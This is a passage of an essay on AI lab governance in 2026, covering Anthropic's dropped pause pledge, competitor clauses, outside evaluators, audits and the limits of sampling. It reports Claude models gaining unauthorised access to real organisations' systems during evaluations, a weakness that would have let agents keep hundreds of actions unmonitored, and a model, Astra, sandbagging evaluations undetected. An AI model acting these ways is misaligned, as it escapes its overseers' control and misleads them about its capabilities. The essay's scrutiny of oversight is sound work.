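Three days before the restart on 1 October, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among its new processes and set review gates, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another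 before release. The document to request is the one that supported the restart.

### Anthropic's removed pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, loosened its main stopping rule when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for safety work, and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models.

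The change does fairly well on question 4. Anthropic made it openly, with a version number and a date, some months before the summer's incidents. A company that kept the pledge and then quietly made an exception would have been harder to hold to account.

The reason for the change is competition. A laboratory that pauses while others carry on may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this argument and blame the way companies, investors and countries interact more than the people involved.

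The case against the change is that the rule lapses when a rival is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether a laboratory's power to stop would hold if competitors continued. For Anthropic, the answer now depends on its lead, so an outsider needs to know who measures that lead and how. A Risk Report may persuade people that they should stop, but unlike a kill metric, it doesn't require them to.

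OpenAI's framework has a competitor clause too. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, then publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The duty to announce the change is worth copying because it gives outsiders a date and a reason they can examine.

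After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cyber evaluations that summer and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

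So removing the pledge did not stop Anthropic from pausing. But these pauses were narrower than the one it had once promised, and Anthropic searched its transcripts because a rival had reported a problem, not because one of its own measurements had crossed a threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, describes 2025 policies under which high-risk cases could be escalated to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The useful evidence of whether this oversight works would be a case that was escalated and refused.

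Anthropic also uses its own models to produce some of its figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that its models had made the ratings. The figure matters because people may lose the ability to check work that AI does faster than they can read it. A model may overrate work by a similar model, or share its blind spots. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. OpenAI should do the same with the AI agents that investigate its alerts.

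### What outside checkers can do

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give third-party evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator with that access could answer several of the ten questions directly, for example by drawing five decisions at random or reading an objection in its original form. Neither promise gives the evaluator power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that, at most laboratories, outsiders can only ask, warn or publish.

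METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year. In October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A contract for embedded evaluators should therefore include a second visit to check the fixes.

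On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI already had a board committee that could review its decisions, so the accord's committee provision adds little there.

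The auditor's value will depend on what it audits and, as with any independent reviewer, on who chooses and pays it. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework without checking whether the framework would stop anything. OpenAI could pass such an audit while leaving "sufficiently" undefined.

Illinois has an audit law, and a company can't withdraw from a law as it can from an accord. But a legal duty to undergo an audit doesn't by itself give anyone the power to halt a model, so the outsider should ask what the auditor may see, whether the public can read the result, and what happens if it is bad.

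Laws have begun to shape the laboratories' paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to California's frontier AI law or the EU AI Act, and exists alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, set out its support for mandatory national safety requirements and, until Congress acts, for state laws in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI could support such laws in principle and still lobby over their details.

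### Why a laboratory is harder to judge than a lender

The lender's staff can reread any of its 30,000 loan files to see whether a recommendation was wrong. A laboratory makes only a few major decisions a year about training or releasing a model. One refusal at OpenAI is informative, but nobody can calculate a meaningful refusal rate from it.

Sampling also works less well for a laboratory than for the lender. The lender expects about two serious errors in every 100 files, so its weekly sample soon shows whether something is wrong. But if each of Anthropic's four incidents had appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 3% chance of including any of them. A laboratory therefore has to search all its transcripts, which in practice means using software to select the ones people read.

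A laboratory also cannot wait for a late indicator to check its early ones, because its tests are meant to predict severe harm, which it hopes never to see. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lender, by contrast, can compare its re-reviews with defaults after a year.

Unlike a loan file, an AI model may also change its behavior in response to being tested. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without their monitors detecting it. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this unprompted, but a low score on a dangerous capability is weaker evidence than it looks if the model can hide what it can do.

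Most of the evidence on both companies is what they chose to publish about themselves, so counting the faults in it would favour whichever laboratory disclosed less. OpenAI can be criticised for its missing thresholds partly because it published its framework, its test results and the dates of its pauses. Outsiders who want more disclosure of this kind should judge a company that admits a gap more leniently than one that publishes nothing.
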